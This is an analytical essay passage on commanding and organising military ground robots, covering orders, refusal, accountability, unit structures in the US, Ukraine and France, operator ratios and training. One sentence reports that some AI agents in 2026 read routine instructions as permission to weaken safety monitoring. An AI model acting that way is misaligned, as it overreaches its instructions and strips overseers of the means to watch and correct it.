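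Bunker's claim that a machine can accept risk is less convincing. Bunker argues that a machine can calculate the possible outcomes, and Hepworth and colleagues agree that machines are well suited to this. But calculating, carrying and accepting a risk are different things. A weather service calculates the risk of a storm, and a parcel on a ship carries it. The captain who decides to sail accepts it, because the captain judges the voyage worth the danger and will have to answer for that judgement.

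A robot can estimate the chance of detection on each route, and it may be destroyed. But it has nothing to lose, and its destruction harms only the people who needed it. In the evacuation story, the robot estimated the risk and the commander accepted it by choosing the route. The unconscious soldier bore most of that risk and was unable to agree to it.

An army that believes its robots accept risk may stop asking which person has accepted it. It would be more accurate to say that machines can estimate and carry risk, but only people can accept it. An order to a robot should name the person who has accepted the danger to everyone the mission could hurt.

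### An order to scout a village

Suppose a captain plans to lead a company past a village at dawn. During the night, the captain tells a lieutenant:

> Find out by 04:00 whether the enemy holds the southern edge of the village, so that the company can use the road past it at dawn. Avoid contact.

These 28 words are enough for a trained officer. Suppose the captain sends an unarmed scouting robot instead. It can plan its own path and recognise people and vehicles, but it does only what its order covers. The right-hand column below shows the order the robot would need, with illustrative distances.

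| The captain's words | What the lieutenant infers | The order to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "whether the enemy holds the southern edge" | Check gardens and ditches as well as houses. Tell soldiers from farmers. Fresh digging is a bad sign. | Watch buildings 1 to 9 from points A, B and C for ten minutes each. Report armed people, vehicles, fresh digging and covered windows. Send the images. |
| "Avoid contact" | Stay unseen, by villagers too. If discovered, do not lead anyone back to the company. | Stay at least 100 metres from every building. Stop if a person comes within 80 metres. If one comes within 40, withdraw to point D, away from the company. |
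| "by 04:00" | Half an answer in time is better than a full one too late. | Send whatever you have by 03:45, even if you have not reached point C. |
| "so that the company can use the road" | A broken bridge matters as much as an enemy post. | Photograph the bridge and the road surface. Report damage, obstacles and possible mines. |
| Nothing | Report a crowd of refugees. Help a wounded comrade. Ask again if the company's plan changes. | Stop and call the operator if you detect friendly soldiers or more than five civilians. Check for a change of orders every 15 minutes. |

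Even the long version of the order does not specify how much risk of discovery the robot should accept to get the information. This matters because the surest way for the robot to avoid contact is to stay far from the village.

In an invented example that shows what is missing, there is an even chance that the enemy holds the southern edge. From 300 metres, the robot would spot an enemy post 60 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of being discovered. At 100 metres, those figures would rise to 90 and 30 per cent.

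| | From 300 metres | From 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that there is a post and the robot misses it | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% |
| Chance of discovery | 5% | 30% |

Going closer cuts the chance of missing a post by 15 percentage points but raises the chance of discovery by 25 points. It is worth doing only if missing the post would be more than about 1.7 times (25 ÷ 15) as bad as being discovered. That is probably true for a company about to walk past the houses within rifle range, but it may not be for one that is still two days away and hoping to surprise the enemy.

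A lieutenant makes this judgement without figures, by remembering why the captain asked. The robot needs a ratio, so the captain has to supply one or rely on a default that an engineer chose months earlier for a different village.

The precise distances also cause problems. If a villager comes out to smoke 70 metres from the robot, it will stay in its ditch until he goes back indoors, even if he is looking the other way and it is already 03:30. An operator who is watching can correct this if the signal holds.

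No captain has time to write such an order from scratch every night. Doctrine can help by defining a few standard robot tasks, each with default distances, reports and limits, so that the captain only has to change the defaults that don't suit this village. Researchers have also worked on languages for commanding robots. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, which borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language, and lets people guide groups of robots with short commands.

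A robot that runs a large language model could infer much of what the captain's own 28 words leave out, perhaps including the importance of the bridge. This saves most of the writing, but the captain no longer knows which inferences the robot will draw. In 2026 some AI agents interpreted their instructions more broadly than anyone had intended, including OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

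Armies already use the back brief to catch misunderstandings: the subordinate explains the plan to the superior before setting off. In the story of the evacuation, the robot's back brief confirms its route and main limits. A captain would learn more by asking about awkward cases, such as what the robot will do if a child walks up to it. Even a good answer proves only that the software can describe the right behaviour, so the platoon should also have seen the robot handle a similar case on exercise.

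### What a robot will not report or refuse

The robot at the village may carry out its order perfectly after the order has stopped making sense. Suppose the captain decides at 02:00 to take the company round the north side instead and, in the hurry, nobody updates the robot. A lieutenant who heard this on the radio would ask whether to look at the northern edge, but the robot keeps photographing the southern road and correctly reports that there is no enemy there.

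The captain can reduce this danger by writing the assumptions into the order. If the order includes "This task assumes that the company will use the southern road and that the bridge is standing," the software has two statements to check, and the robot can stop and call the operator if a message or camera image contradicts either one. It will still miss assumptions the captain did not think to write down, which are often the ones that fail.

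Refusal is a harder problem. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and armies rely on at least some of them to do it. At My Lai, Vietnam, in March 1968, several American soldiers refused Lt. William Calley's orders to shoot villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of civilians, had some of them flown out, and reported the killing. Human refusal saved lives that day, but it is an unreliable protection, since most of the soldiers on the ground did not refuse and hundreds of people died.

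Engineers can build a kind of refusal into a robot by blocking its gun outside a marked area or near a listed hospital, whatever the operator commands. In effect, people made these refusals earlier, for situations they foresaw. If an officer marks a column of refugees as an enemy unit, a robot that relies on the marking has no basis for blocking the attack. It also will not detect that the officer sounds drunk or wants revenge.

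Wing Commander Guy Edwards takes a more favourable view of machine obedience in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, arguing that robots are highly unlikely to break rules, whereas combat stress, provocation and bad leadership have often led people to break them. A robot with a black box recorder would also make it easier to investigate what happened, and its reports might discourage nearby soldiers from committing crimes. These are real advantages, and such recordings could have mattered a great deal after the My Lai massacre, which the Army concealed for more than a year.

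But Edwards also accepts that blind adherence to regulations has caused harm their writers could not have foreseen. Blocking a robot's gun can also be wrong, for instance if the listed hospital closed last month and the enemy now fires from its roof. Doctrine should name who may lift such a block and require the robot to record when it is lifted. The operator should not be able to lift it alone, because the block exists partly to stop an operator who is angry or mistaken.

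### Who answers for what the robot does

An American court-martial convicted Calley in 1971. He had claimed to be following orders from his company commander, Capt. Ernest Medina, but another court-martial acquitted Medina later that year. The two officers disagreed about what Medina had ordered. The courts could judge them separately because there was a responsible person at each level.

If a robot had been in Calley's place, the captain would have been the only person in that chain of command to try. A court could ask whether the captain gave an unlawful order or recklessly sent a machine that was unfit for the task. If the captain gave a lawful order and the robot killed people in a way that nobody expected, perhaps nobody would be guilty of a crime.

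Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that people make a chain of decisions before any weapon reaches the battlefield, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Edwards similarly reasons that commanders and operators who oversee a robot must bear some responsibility for its actions.

Both arguments work better for military responsibility than for criminal guilt. An army can hold a captain responsible for everything the company does, even things the captain could not have foreseen, and can remove the captain from command. A criminal court generally needs more, such as intent or recklessness, but the designer, the tester and the officer who approved the robot may each have made only a small, reasonable mistake.

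The comparison with working dogs suggests that an army can fairly hold one person responsible for a robot only if it gives that person the time and information to know the robot well. It is reasonable to blame a handler who has trained with a dog, knows its faults and could have held it back, but much less reasonable to blame a captain who received a robot the day before, with new software and no account of what had changed.

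The army should keep a record of every mission that could hurt someone. The record would list the exact order, who gave it, the software version, the tasks the robot was approved for, and who could stop the robot. Investigators could then find out whether the fault lay in the order, the machine, or the decision to give that order to that machine.

### Meaningful human command

Some writers would build doctrine around command rather than control. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" into the debate in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues describe Devitt's version as using "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would decide in advance which well-defined actions a machine may take in a range of situations. Permission to fire on armoured vehicles on one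 road between 02:00 and 04:00 would be one such directive.

The comparison with medicine is useful but imperfect. Patients make these decisions about their own bodies, while a commander's directive mostly endangers other people, who have not agreed to it.

Hepworth and colleagues propose a version that goes further, which they call "human command, AI-supported control". The commander gives the machine an intent and limits, and the machine itself chooses the actions to achieve that intent. It may even divide its task and delegate parts to other machines. People keep authority over the mission and its outcome.

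There is a good case for giving orders to machines the way commanders give them to people. An enemy can jam the signal that close human control depends on, and armies have long dealt with lost contact by telling subordinates what to achieve before they go out of reach. Commanders already know how to write an intent, set limits and demand a back brief, so they would not have to learn a new system for machines. The approach would also cover supply robots and planning software, which the debate about autonomous weapons tends to neglect.

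In the story, the army has trained, evaluated and certified the robot for evacuation in the months before the operation. Hepworth and colleagues also want commanders to practise with the machines and learn their limits, and they particularly stress communication between the commander and the robot. This emphasis is in tension with an argument that depends on lost signals, but much of the communication can take place before the robot leaves.

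The main objection is that mission command gives subordinates freedom on the condition that they can be held accountable for how they use it, and a machine cannot be. A lieutenant may depart from the captain's plan because the lieutenant will later have to explain why, and may lose a career or go to prison. The risk of punishment makes most people think before they act. A robot faces no such risk, so delegating to it rests entirely on its design, its test results and the commander's written orders.

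Hepworth and colleagues reply that accountability should rest on the controls and norms of the whole team, at the level of the military unit, rather than on one person's ability to override a robot. This is a fair description of how armies prevent accidents, but it is a weaker way to decide who was at fault. People in a unit can all blame one another, so the unit still needs a named person accountable for each robot.

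The objection is most serious for weapons. If a supply robot misreads its commander's intent, the platoon may go without water for a night, which is usually tolerable, but if an armed robot does, people may die before anyone notices the mistake. It would therefore make sense to use intent-based orders for robots that move, carry and watch, and to keep guns under short directives like Devitt's, with a person still looking at each human target. An armed robot should also not pass its permission to fire to another machine, since the commander could then lose track of which machine has it.

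### Cadets and orders from machines

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke have argued that future soldiers may take orders from machines instead of giving them. Supporters of human-machine teams often call them "centaurs", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, because a person directs the machine. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will be more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, because AI will make the decisions and people will carry them out.

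Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College and Sparrow surveyed American cadets about these arrangements in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed robots than in one where the machine gave the directions. Researchers often assume, by contrast, that cadets will readily trust AI in war. Hepworth and colleagues give no percentages, so it is unclear how strong the cadets' preference was.

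The preference may not last, since an army could apparently teach soldiers to follow machines. In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Lushenko said the research had also found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. Henschke pointed out in the same conversation that whether the machines would deserve that trust is a separate question.

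*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024, Modern War Institute) reports that officers further into their careers also questioned the merits of human-machine teams in an imagined war between the United States and an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko surveyed officers at two war colleges in October 2023, varying nine features of the technology. The officers' trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how well regulators oversaw it. The sample was not representative of the American forces. Lushenko suspects that senior officers have learned to support technology they do not trust, because their superiors describe it as essential for staying ahead of an enemy.

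These surveys measured what people said they would do. Samotin (2026) reports an experiment on responses to a machine's recommendations, in which 236 West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public with similar backgrounds. This is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey, and the result may not hold for a lieutenant who is short of sleep in the third week of a battle.

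Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* uses the term "minotaur drift" for what happens when a tool meant to help people think begins to direct them. This could happen to a small unit without anyone choosing it. A platoon might start with software that suggests where to send its robots. After a month of good suggestions, the lieutenant approves them without looking. When the software then recommends sending two soldiers to recover a robot stuck in the open, they go because the last forty recommendations were fine.

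Sparrow mentions another drawback. Soldiers who are asked what they are doing at a checkpoint and answer that a computer sent them are unlikely to win over the local population.

Lushenko described an exercise at the War College that could help. One group of students planned an operation without AI, another used AI to check for anything it had missed, and a third used AI from the start. When the groups compared their experiences, they concluded that people need enough expertise to recognise when the AI's output is nonsense. Sparrow made a similar point about airlines, which have done well with automation partly by training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong.

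## Placing robots and their operators in a unit

A lieutenant can give a robot sensible orders only if somebody in the unit knows how to operate it, repair it and explain what it can't do. Armies have not settled where to place these people and their robots. They can assign them to ordinary squads, group them in a specialist platoon that supports the infantry companies, or set up a separate robot unit with its own commander and workshop.

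A rifle squad with its own robot can use it without asking another unit. The operator already knows the other soldiers, sees the same ground and hears the same orders. But an American squad has only nine soldiers, and it would lose one to steering the robot and perhaps another to guarding the operator. Every squad would also need batteries, a charger and someone who can repair a broken track, and its robot would sit idle whenever the squad rested.

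In a specialist platoon, skilled people can practise together and cover for one another, and one officer can place all the robots to suit the company's plan. But there are never enough specialist platoons for every company. If a battalion has three rifle companies and one robotics platoon that can split in two, at least one company has to fight without robots.

A separate unit makes most sense where repair is the main difficulty. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* explains that Ukrainian units that buy from only one or two makers can be left without working robots by a missile strike on a factory or a missing part from China. Buying from many makers reduces that risk, but it requires a much wider range of spare parts and specialists who know a dozen different systems. No single squad could keep such a specialist busy. The drawback of a separate unit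 is that a company that wants water delivered tonight has to compete for its robots with every other company in the brigade.

Tactical doctrine depends on a standard unit structure, but Chaney's white paper finds that none exists for units with ground robots. A manual can specify where a platoon leader should put the machine guns because every rifle platoon has them, with crews of a known size. It can't give similar advice about "the robotics platoon" if one battalion has 18 operators, another has two, and a third keeps its robots in storage. An officer who moves between those battalions has to learn the job again, and the army can't calculate how many mechanics to train.

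CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector* reports that Ukraine's front-line forces began forming specialised teams on their own initiative, while the state created a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The 25th Airborne Brigade, whose Bizon carried the wounded paratrooper near Pokrovsk, set up a pilot ground-robot company to test the machines in combat. By August 2026 it was using them for supply, evacuation and fire missions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026).

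Where an army places a robot can depend on how much support the robot needs. A soldier can carry a small throwable robot in a pack and use it for a minute at a doorway, so it can belong to the squad. A robot with a heavy machine gun needs a crew, a trailer and a supply of ammunition, so it probably belongs with specialists.

### The American platoon of 18

The U.S. Army's experimental robotics platoon, formed in September 2023, is a well-documented example of the specialist option. All 18 members were infantry soldiers. On paper, they formed a headquarters and two squads, each with both air and ground robots. Young and Winstead describe how the platoon regrouped its robots into an air section and a ground section for the experiments.

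| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4: platoon leader, platoon sergeant, radio operator who also drives, second driver | Two light trucks |
| Air section | 5: a staff sergeant in charge of a "hunter" team and a "killer" team | One reconnaissance drone, one drone that drops up to four bombs, and loitering munitions, which circle before diving into a target |
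| Ground section | 9: a staff sergeant, two teams of three and one team of two | Three ORIGIN robots, usually with machine guns, two robot dogs and two small reconnaissance drones |

The headquarters has two trucks so that the platoon leader and the platoon sergeant can each go where a problem comes up. In the ground section, a team leader fires the ORIGIN's gun and a second soldier drives the robot. Teams of three have a third soldier for the robot dog. The section leader directs the three ORIGINs roughly as a sergeant directs ordinary machine guns, by controlling how fast they fire and making sure they do not all stop at once.

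The platoon normally works as a whole, and Young and Winstead consider it less effective to lend out the air and ground sections separately. But the dog operators sometimes left their section to help a rifle platoon clear a building. They moved with the rifle platoon's lead squad, in effect putting the robots back into a squad, and reported what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs.

The Army arrived at the number 18 by building the platoon around the people and machines it had. Young and Winstead describe the result as the smallest structure thought to be effective.

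### People per robot

The section has nine soldiers for five ground robots, or 1.8 soldiers per robot. The two small drones don't lower this ratio, because the dog operators fly them only when they aren't using the dogs. Adding half of the headquarters raises it to 2.2. If only the armed robots count, the section has three soldiers per armed robot, before any mechanics are added.

Three soldiers is also the usual crew for a medium machine gun on foot: one fires, one assists and one carries ammunition. So the armed robot frees few soldiers, if any, but it moves the crew away from the gun, which is where the enemy is most likely to aim. That may well justify forming the platoon, but a battalion that does so without extra recruits has to take 18 soldiers from its infantry, the equivalent of two rifle squads.

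Claims about how much manpower robots save often leave out the people needed to run them. According to the Lowy Institute, Brig. Gen. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, has argued that robots might allow a 30 per cent cut in front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and that the cut could eventually reach 80 per cent. Both figures cover only the front line, and the Transatlantic Dialogue Center points out that more robots also require more operators, technicians and planners. If a brigade took 100 soldiers out of its trenches but needed 70 more people to run the robots, it would need only 30 fewer people overall.

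Those 70 jobs may be easier to fill, though, because a soldier with a bad knee can still work at a screen. A brigade short of infantry may have several such soldiers.

Robots probably save the most labour in supply. The Ukrainian Termit robot took about five hours for each supply trip. If two people ran it, each trip took ten hours of work. A load of 250 kilograms would replace 12 or 13 loads on soldiers' backs, so the robot saves labour whenever a soldier needs more than about 48 minutes to carry one load forward and walk back. If a mechanic also works five hours per trip, that threshold rises to 72 minutes. Many walks to forward positions in Ukraine presumably take longer than that.

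### How the 3rd Assault Brigade divides the work

The ground-robot battalion of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade has gone further than most in separating transport robots from combat robots. Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, the commander whose robot held the position for 45 days. His unit, NC13, now carries out only strike missions, while another unit, NOVA, handles supply and evacuation for the whole brigade and helps the rest of the corps.

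NC13 started as a robot platoon inside an assault battalion. Until the summer of 2025 it worked on supply and evacuation and passed what it learned to the brigade. It then turned to fighting. After the 45-day defence and an assault in which robots captured enemy soldiers, Biletskyi ordered it to become a separate unit.

Putting supply and strike robots in separate units gives the strike crews time to plan and rehearse. A mixed unit would face constant pressure to use its armed robots' crews for deliveries, because supply is needed every day, unlike fighting. But with two units, the brigade has to find two sets of leaders, and one unit may have idle operators while the other is short of them.

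Zinkevych's career suggests how a separate unit can keep the infantry's confidence. He began the war as a driver and medic, evacuated wounded soldiers, and fought as an assault soldier and group commander before he began working with robots, so an infantry officer who asks NC13 for help is talking to someone who has done the officer's job.

The unit's claim to have saved 6,000 lives is much weaker. Zinkevych explained that 6,000 is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and NC13 would send two explosive robots instead. Most of the soldiers replaced would have survived their missions, so the number of lives saved must be far lower.

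The total is hard to reproduce even as a count of people replaced. NC13 reported more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and more than 400 strikes in nine months. At eight people each, that would be about 4,500 people, and probably fewer because some of the strikes likely took place during the other missions. Larger assaults may explain why the total is higher. The total also leaves out the operators, mechanics and drone crews who made each mission possible.

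### France's Pendragon project

France is planning a more ambitious unit, in which a few soldiers supervise a large number of machines. AMIAD, the French defence ministry's artificial intelligence agency, runs the project, called Pendragon. The press note *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), from the Ministère des Armées, describes a future unit of 75 drones and ground robots that can coordinate with one another to reach a military objective.

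About 60 of the 75 would be aerial drones and 10 to 15 would be ground robots, according to ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which cites the French magazine Le Point. The ground robots would carry supplies, machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. According to the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, which also cites Le Point, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the project's tactics said that instead of risking 120 to 130 soldiers, the army would have about 15 soldiers in the rear control and coordinate machines.

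Pendragon's ratio is five machines per soldier. The American ground section has almost two soldiers per machine, and at that ratio Pendragon would need 18 to 27 people for its ground robots alone. The French robots weigh two to three tonnes each, so people must also transport, refuel and repair them. The 15 soldiers are probably the operators rather than everyone the unit needs.

The comparison with an infantry company is also generous to Pendragon, because a company does more than attack. Its soldiers search cellars, guard prisoners, treat one another's wounds and stay in a village for weeks after taking it. Pendragon could take over some of a company's most dangerous work, but the army would still need the company.

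Pendragon was still in trials in the summer of 2026. A new phase began on 14 January at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, the officers' training camp in Brittany, with a hydrogen-powered ground robot named Hermione, according to Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV*. The ministry planned to show Vautrin, the minister, part of the robot fleet on 19 June. In July the army told journalists that Pendragon was "le coup d'après", the next move (Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon*, 2026), rather than a copy of what Ukraine was doing. The army intends to present the unit in the summer of 2027.

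*La guerre des drones*, a report for the French Senate, calls Pendragon a necessary step but too small for the change that France needs (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). Theatrum Belli's *Espoirs et limites de la robotique de combat terrestre* expresses doubt that formations of ground robots will fight autonomously any time soon. A drone in a swarm can follow its leader through open air, but a ground robot following its leader has to find its own way round ditches, walls and fallen trees. This objection applies much more to Pendragon's 10 to 15 ground robots than to its 60 drones.

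Accounts of the human role in Pendragon differ. The ministry calls it an autonomous combat unit, and its programme for the minister's visit included a demonstration of automated identification and firing. The lieutenant colonel spoke of soldiers controlling the machines remotely. It is unclear from these accounts whether a person will approve each shot.

The senators' report gives a clue to official thinking, though it discusses partly autonomous French weapons in general. The senators write that an operator no longer needs to be "in the loop" for each decision to fire and can instead be "on the loop". They use "on the loop" for somebody who sets the conditions for the machine's autonomy beforehand and need not be watching when it fires, whereas many writers use it for somebody who watches the machine and can stop it. The senators give missiles that nobody can redirect after launch as an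 existing example of their sense.

*Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a study from the École de guerre économique, a Paris school of economic intelligence, recommends a formal French doctrine that would guarantee meaningful human control over the decision to fire, and recommends that designers build that control into Pendragon from the start. This is good advice. If the army designs the control screens for 15 people and 75 machines before deciding that a person must look at each human target, it may find it has too few people to do so.

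### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers have a simple formula for this, which came out of work at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. They call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out":

*fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.*

One operator can run five supply robots, a fan-out of five, if each robot drives for four minutes before it needs one minute of help. The operator helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. If the robots enter a wood and need help after every minute of driving, the fan-out drops to two. A teleoperated robot can't work unattended, so its fan-out is one. The American ORIGIN has both a driver and a gunner, so its fan-out is one half.

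The formula overestimates how many robots one operator can handle, because it leaves out the time the operator needs to recall what each robot was doing and the time robots spend waiting for attention. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to a model of one person supervising several simulated drones, and the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 per cent. The biggest cause was operators losing track of the situation and not noticing that a drone needed them. A cut of that size would reduce a fan-out of five to less than two.

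Experiments with people also show that adding robots eventually lowers performance. In 2009 Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues had participants search for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots. Participants who both chose the robots' paths and searched through their cameras did best with 8. Their workload rose with every increase, and each robot achieved less.

Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had commanded a swarm of about 100 small aerial and ground robots on an urban training site. The field exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021, as part of a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, the commander picked from ready-made tactics, such as surrounding a building, rather than steering the robots, and the software assigned robots to carry out each tactic.

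The researchers estimated that the commander's workload often crossed their threshold for overload during the missions, yet the commander completed them. This is evidence that a ratio like Pendragon's is possible, but it has limits. The commander came from the team that had built the system, and other people had to lay out the robots, change their batteries and collect them afterwards. The commander also wasn't deciding whether a hundred separate targets were lawful.

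An army could therefore accurately report 100 robots per person or half a robot per person, depending on what the person has to do. Self-driving software has improved a great deal since 2009 and will keep lengthening the time a robot can work unattended, but it does much less to shorten the time a person needs for careful observation, for example when looking at a man in a ditch.

A manual should also set the number of robots per operator by peak demand rather than average demand, or state which robots the operator may abandon when several need help at once. Supply robots on separate, quiet roads will seldom all need help at the same time, but five robots caught in one ambush will. If the operator spends a minute on each, the last robot waits four minutes. One operator could be assigned many supply robots driving at night behind the front, but a robot carrying a casualty should have its own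 operator.

### Operators slightly to the rear

An operator also needs somewhere to work. De Boisboissel argues that soldiers in contact with the enemy cannot drive robots. Citing Goya's study, he says a soldier in intense combat can keep track of about seven things at most. The soldier's weapon, surroundings, orders and comrades take up nearly all of that capacity, so the soldier may forget that the robot is there.

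He concludes that operators should work slightly behind the fighting, where it is safer and they can think. They would form a "robotic support" group close to the commander, so that the robots' movements fit the plan. The group would drive every robot in contact with the enemy, including expendable ones that blow holes in walls. But infantry at the front could ask to take over a robot, since they may see better than the operator how to get it round the next corner.

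This arrangement is sensible, but the handover is awkward. If the operator and the squad each think the other has control of the robot, an armed machine is in the open with nobody in charge. Pilots deal with the same problem by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the other pilot to confirm. Robot crews could adopt this habit at no cost, though the infantry would need a second controller and enough training to use it.

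De Boisboissel doesn't say how far back "slightly" is. In the American platoon, the air section's operators stayed just behind the most advanced soldiers. The operator in the 45-day defence sat about 10 kilometres away, which was probably wise because Russian drones were hunting for operators. But an operator that far away loses the infantry's trust, as de Boisboissel warns, and in Ukraine an operator close enough to earn that trust may be too close to survive.

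Distance matters less if the soldiers already know one another. De Boisboissel recommends that operators and infantry spend time together outside exercises, so that the infantry do not come to see the operators as a separate kind of fighter. NC13's operators at least belong to the same brigade as the infantry in front of them. A specialist platoon that arrived the night before an attack would not have that advantage. So a battalion should usually attach the same operators to the same company, even when another team is free.

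The status of robot operators also matters. An essay in the 2024 issue on organisation of Ares & Athena, a journal from a British Army think tank, compares the arrival of robots with the change from sail to steam, which upset sailors' traditions and ranks as well as their tactics. The essay suggests that armies may have to admire somebody other than the "door kicker", perhaps a figure more like an orchestra conductor. In practice, a company commander who has to give up two soldiers for the robotics platoon will be tempted to send the two the company needs least. Young and Winstead therefore want battalion and company commanders to select the members themselves. They add that these soldiers could come from any military trade.

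### What operators and leaders learn

The soldiers of the American platoon became proficient with all their machines in about a week. After roughly two weeks they had what Young and Winstead call "complete mastery", including the ability to find and fix faults. Trainers and the manufacturers' staff helped them, which most units in a war would not have. NC13's course takes a month and a half, so "complete mastery" may overstate what the soldiers learned in two weeks.

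After learning the controls, the platoon held exercises without troops, in which leaders worked out how to coordinate the machines and how robots would change the pace of an operation. It then trained in the field against an opposing force that was free to act as it chose. Operators discover different kinds of failure at each stage, such as a loose cable in the workshop or, in the field, an enemy who has noticed that the robot always comes down the same track.

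For these exercises, the unit needs land, airspace for its drones, and permission to use several radio frequencies. Without the airspace and frequencies, a platoon may practise with half its machines switched off and not discover the problems this causes until it is in battle.

The three-week Fort Benning course is for leaders who will plan with robots rather than drive them. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, reports that the Army planned three pilot courses in the 2026 fiscal year. In the first week, students learn about types of autonomous systems and ground robots, then plan an operation as a company commander against an instructor playing an enemy who adapts to what they do. The second week covers small drones and their limits, radio frequency management, and the effects of terrain and weather.

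The course pays proper attention to the robots' limits, and its director, Capt. Alison Darby, wants graduates to understand these as well as what the robots can do. But the exercises Murnin describes test decisions and plans, so a student can plan a route around mud on a map without ever having waited two hours for a robot to get out of it. The course would benefit from an extra day in which instructors secretly disable the students' robots one after another.

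The choice of students also leaves a gap. The course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for sergeants first class and above. Staff sergeants, who led the air and ground sections in the experimental platoon, rank one step too low to attend. The Army is therefore training the people who will request robots before it trains many of those who will have to turn requests down.

Any course also goes out of date quickly. The French senators cite an estimate that each side in Ukraine takes six weeks on average to counter the other's new technology. NC13's course is also six weeks long, so what students learn on the first day may no longer work by the last. Matlack and Gill, in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, criticise traditional training for starting with a weapon and ending with a "static end user". Short refresher courses every couple of months might do more good than a longer first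 course. Ukraine at least has more places to teach operators now. It opened its first school for ground-robot operators in November 2024, and by mid-2026 the defence ministry had certified seven private ones, according to War on the Rocks.

Training should teach soldiers to trust a robot about as much as it deserves, and a platoon sergeant can see when training has failed to do this. Soldiers with too much trust, which includes automation bias, tend to drop precautions they used to take. They stop watching the side that the robot is covering, or they carry less water because a robot has always brought more. An operator stops asking the drone crew for a second look.

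Soldiers who trust a robot too little repeat its work or don't use it. A squad sends a soldier to look into a room that the robot dog has just searched, or leaves the robot in the back of a truck for the whole exercise. In the American experiments, soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots could make first contact. Habit or excitement could explain this just as well as distrust, so the sergeant should ask the soldiers why they fired early before ordering more training.

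It is also sometimes right to check a room twice. If the robot dog misses a hidden person in one out of ten occupied rooms, a squad that relies on it to clear 20 rooms should expect to miss somebody in two of them if all are occupied, and in far fewer if most are empty. Soldiers need to know that error rate, and roughly how many rooms the enemy is likely to be using, before they can decide how much checking is worth the danger. The platoon can measure the error rate on exercise by hiding people and counting how often the dog misses them.

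To counter dependence on the robot, de Boisboissel recommends training both with it and without it. The robot should sometimes drop out without warning halfway through an exercise, for example while the squad is crossing a street behind it.

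## Planning an attack in which robots go first

The U.S. Army wants robots, rather than soldiers, to be the first to meet the enemy in an attack. Its slogan for this is "no blood for first contact."

First contact is often the most dangerous moment for the soldiers in front. The defenders have usually dug in and measured the distances, while the leading soldiers may not learn where a machine gun is until it fires at them. Armies have long limited this danger by having as few soldiers as possible make first contact. A platoon sends one team of four ahead, so that an ambush catches only those four and the others are free to respond.

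Rainey wanted machines to take over from those four. He told an audience in Virginia that the Army had "the ability, and I think the moral responsibility" to stop sacrificing soldiers to make first contact with the enemy, Military Times reported. He described a practice assault on a building at Fort Moore (now Fort Benning). Robots laid a smoke screen, and others with tethered drones jammed enemy signals. Small drones placed camera robots on the roofs, and smaller ones flew in through the windows and sent back a plan of the interior. Robot dogs went inside to look for enemy troops. Twenty soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed the open ground behind the smoke.

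U.S. doctrine recognises nine forms of contact, including obstacles, aircraft and artillery. Young and Winstead assign ground robots to make first contact in only one of these forms, direct fire, which means shooting at a target in view. Mines, shells and drones can still reach soldiers well behind the robots. In Ukraine, Russian drones hunt for operators, so an army could send robots first every time and still lose an operator before anyone shot at a robot.

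### Three forward lines

Commanders draw a line on the map, called the forward line of own troops, to mark the soldiers who are farthest forward. The experimental robotics platoon added two lines ahead of it. The forward line of robotics in the air marks the drones that are farthest forward. A second line, between that one and the soldiers, marks the ground robots that are farthest forward.

| Line, from the enemy's side | What is there | Where people decide |
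|---|---|---|
| Forward line of robotics, air | Scouting drones, armed drones, loitering munitions | Operators behind the soldiers' line choose where to look. The supported commander can order a strike. |
| Forward line of robotics, ground | Armed robots and robot dogs | The section leader controls the rate of fire. Each gunner aims and shoots. |
| Forward line of own troops | Rifle squads | Their leaders decide when to open fire. The company commander decides when to send them in. |

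The lines show everyone where a mortar shell that falls short may destroy a machine, between the ground robots and the soldiers, and where it may kill somebody, behind the soldiers' line. Drones need more than a flat map because a shell on its way to the enemy can pass through the same air. Young and Winstead therefore want three-dimensional control measures that give each aircraft a height and a period of time.

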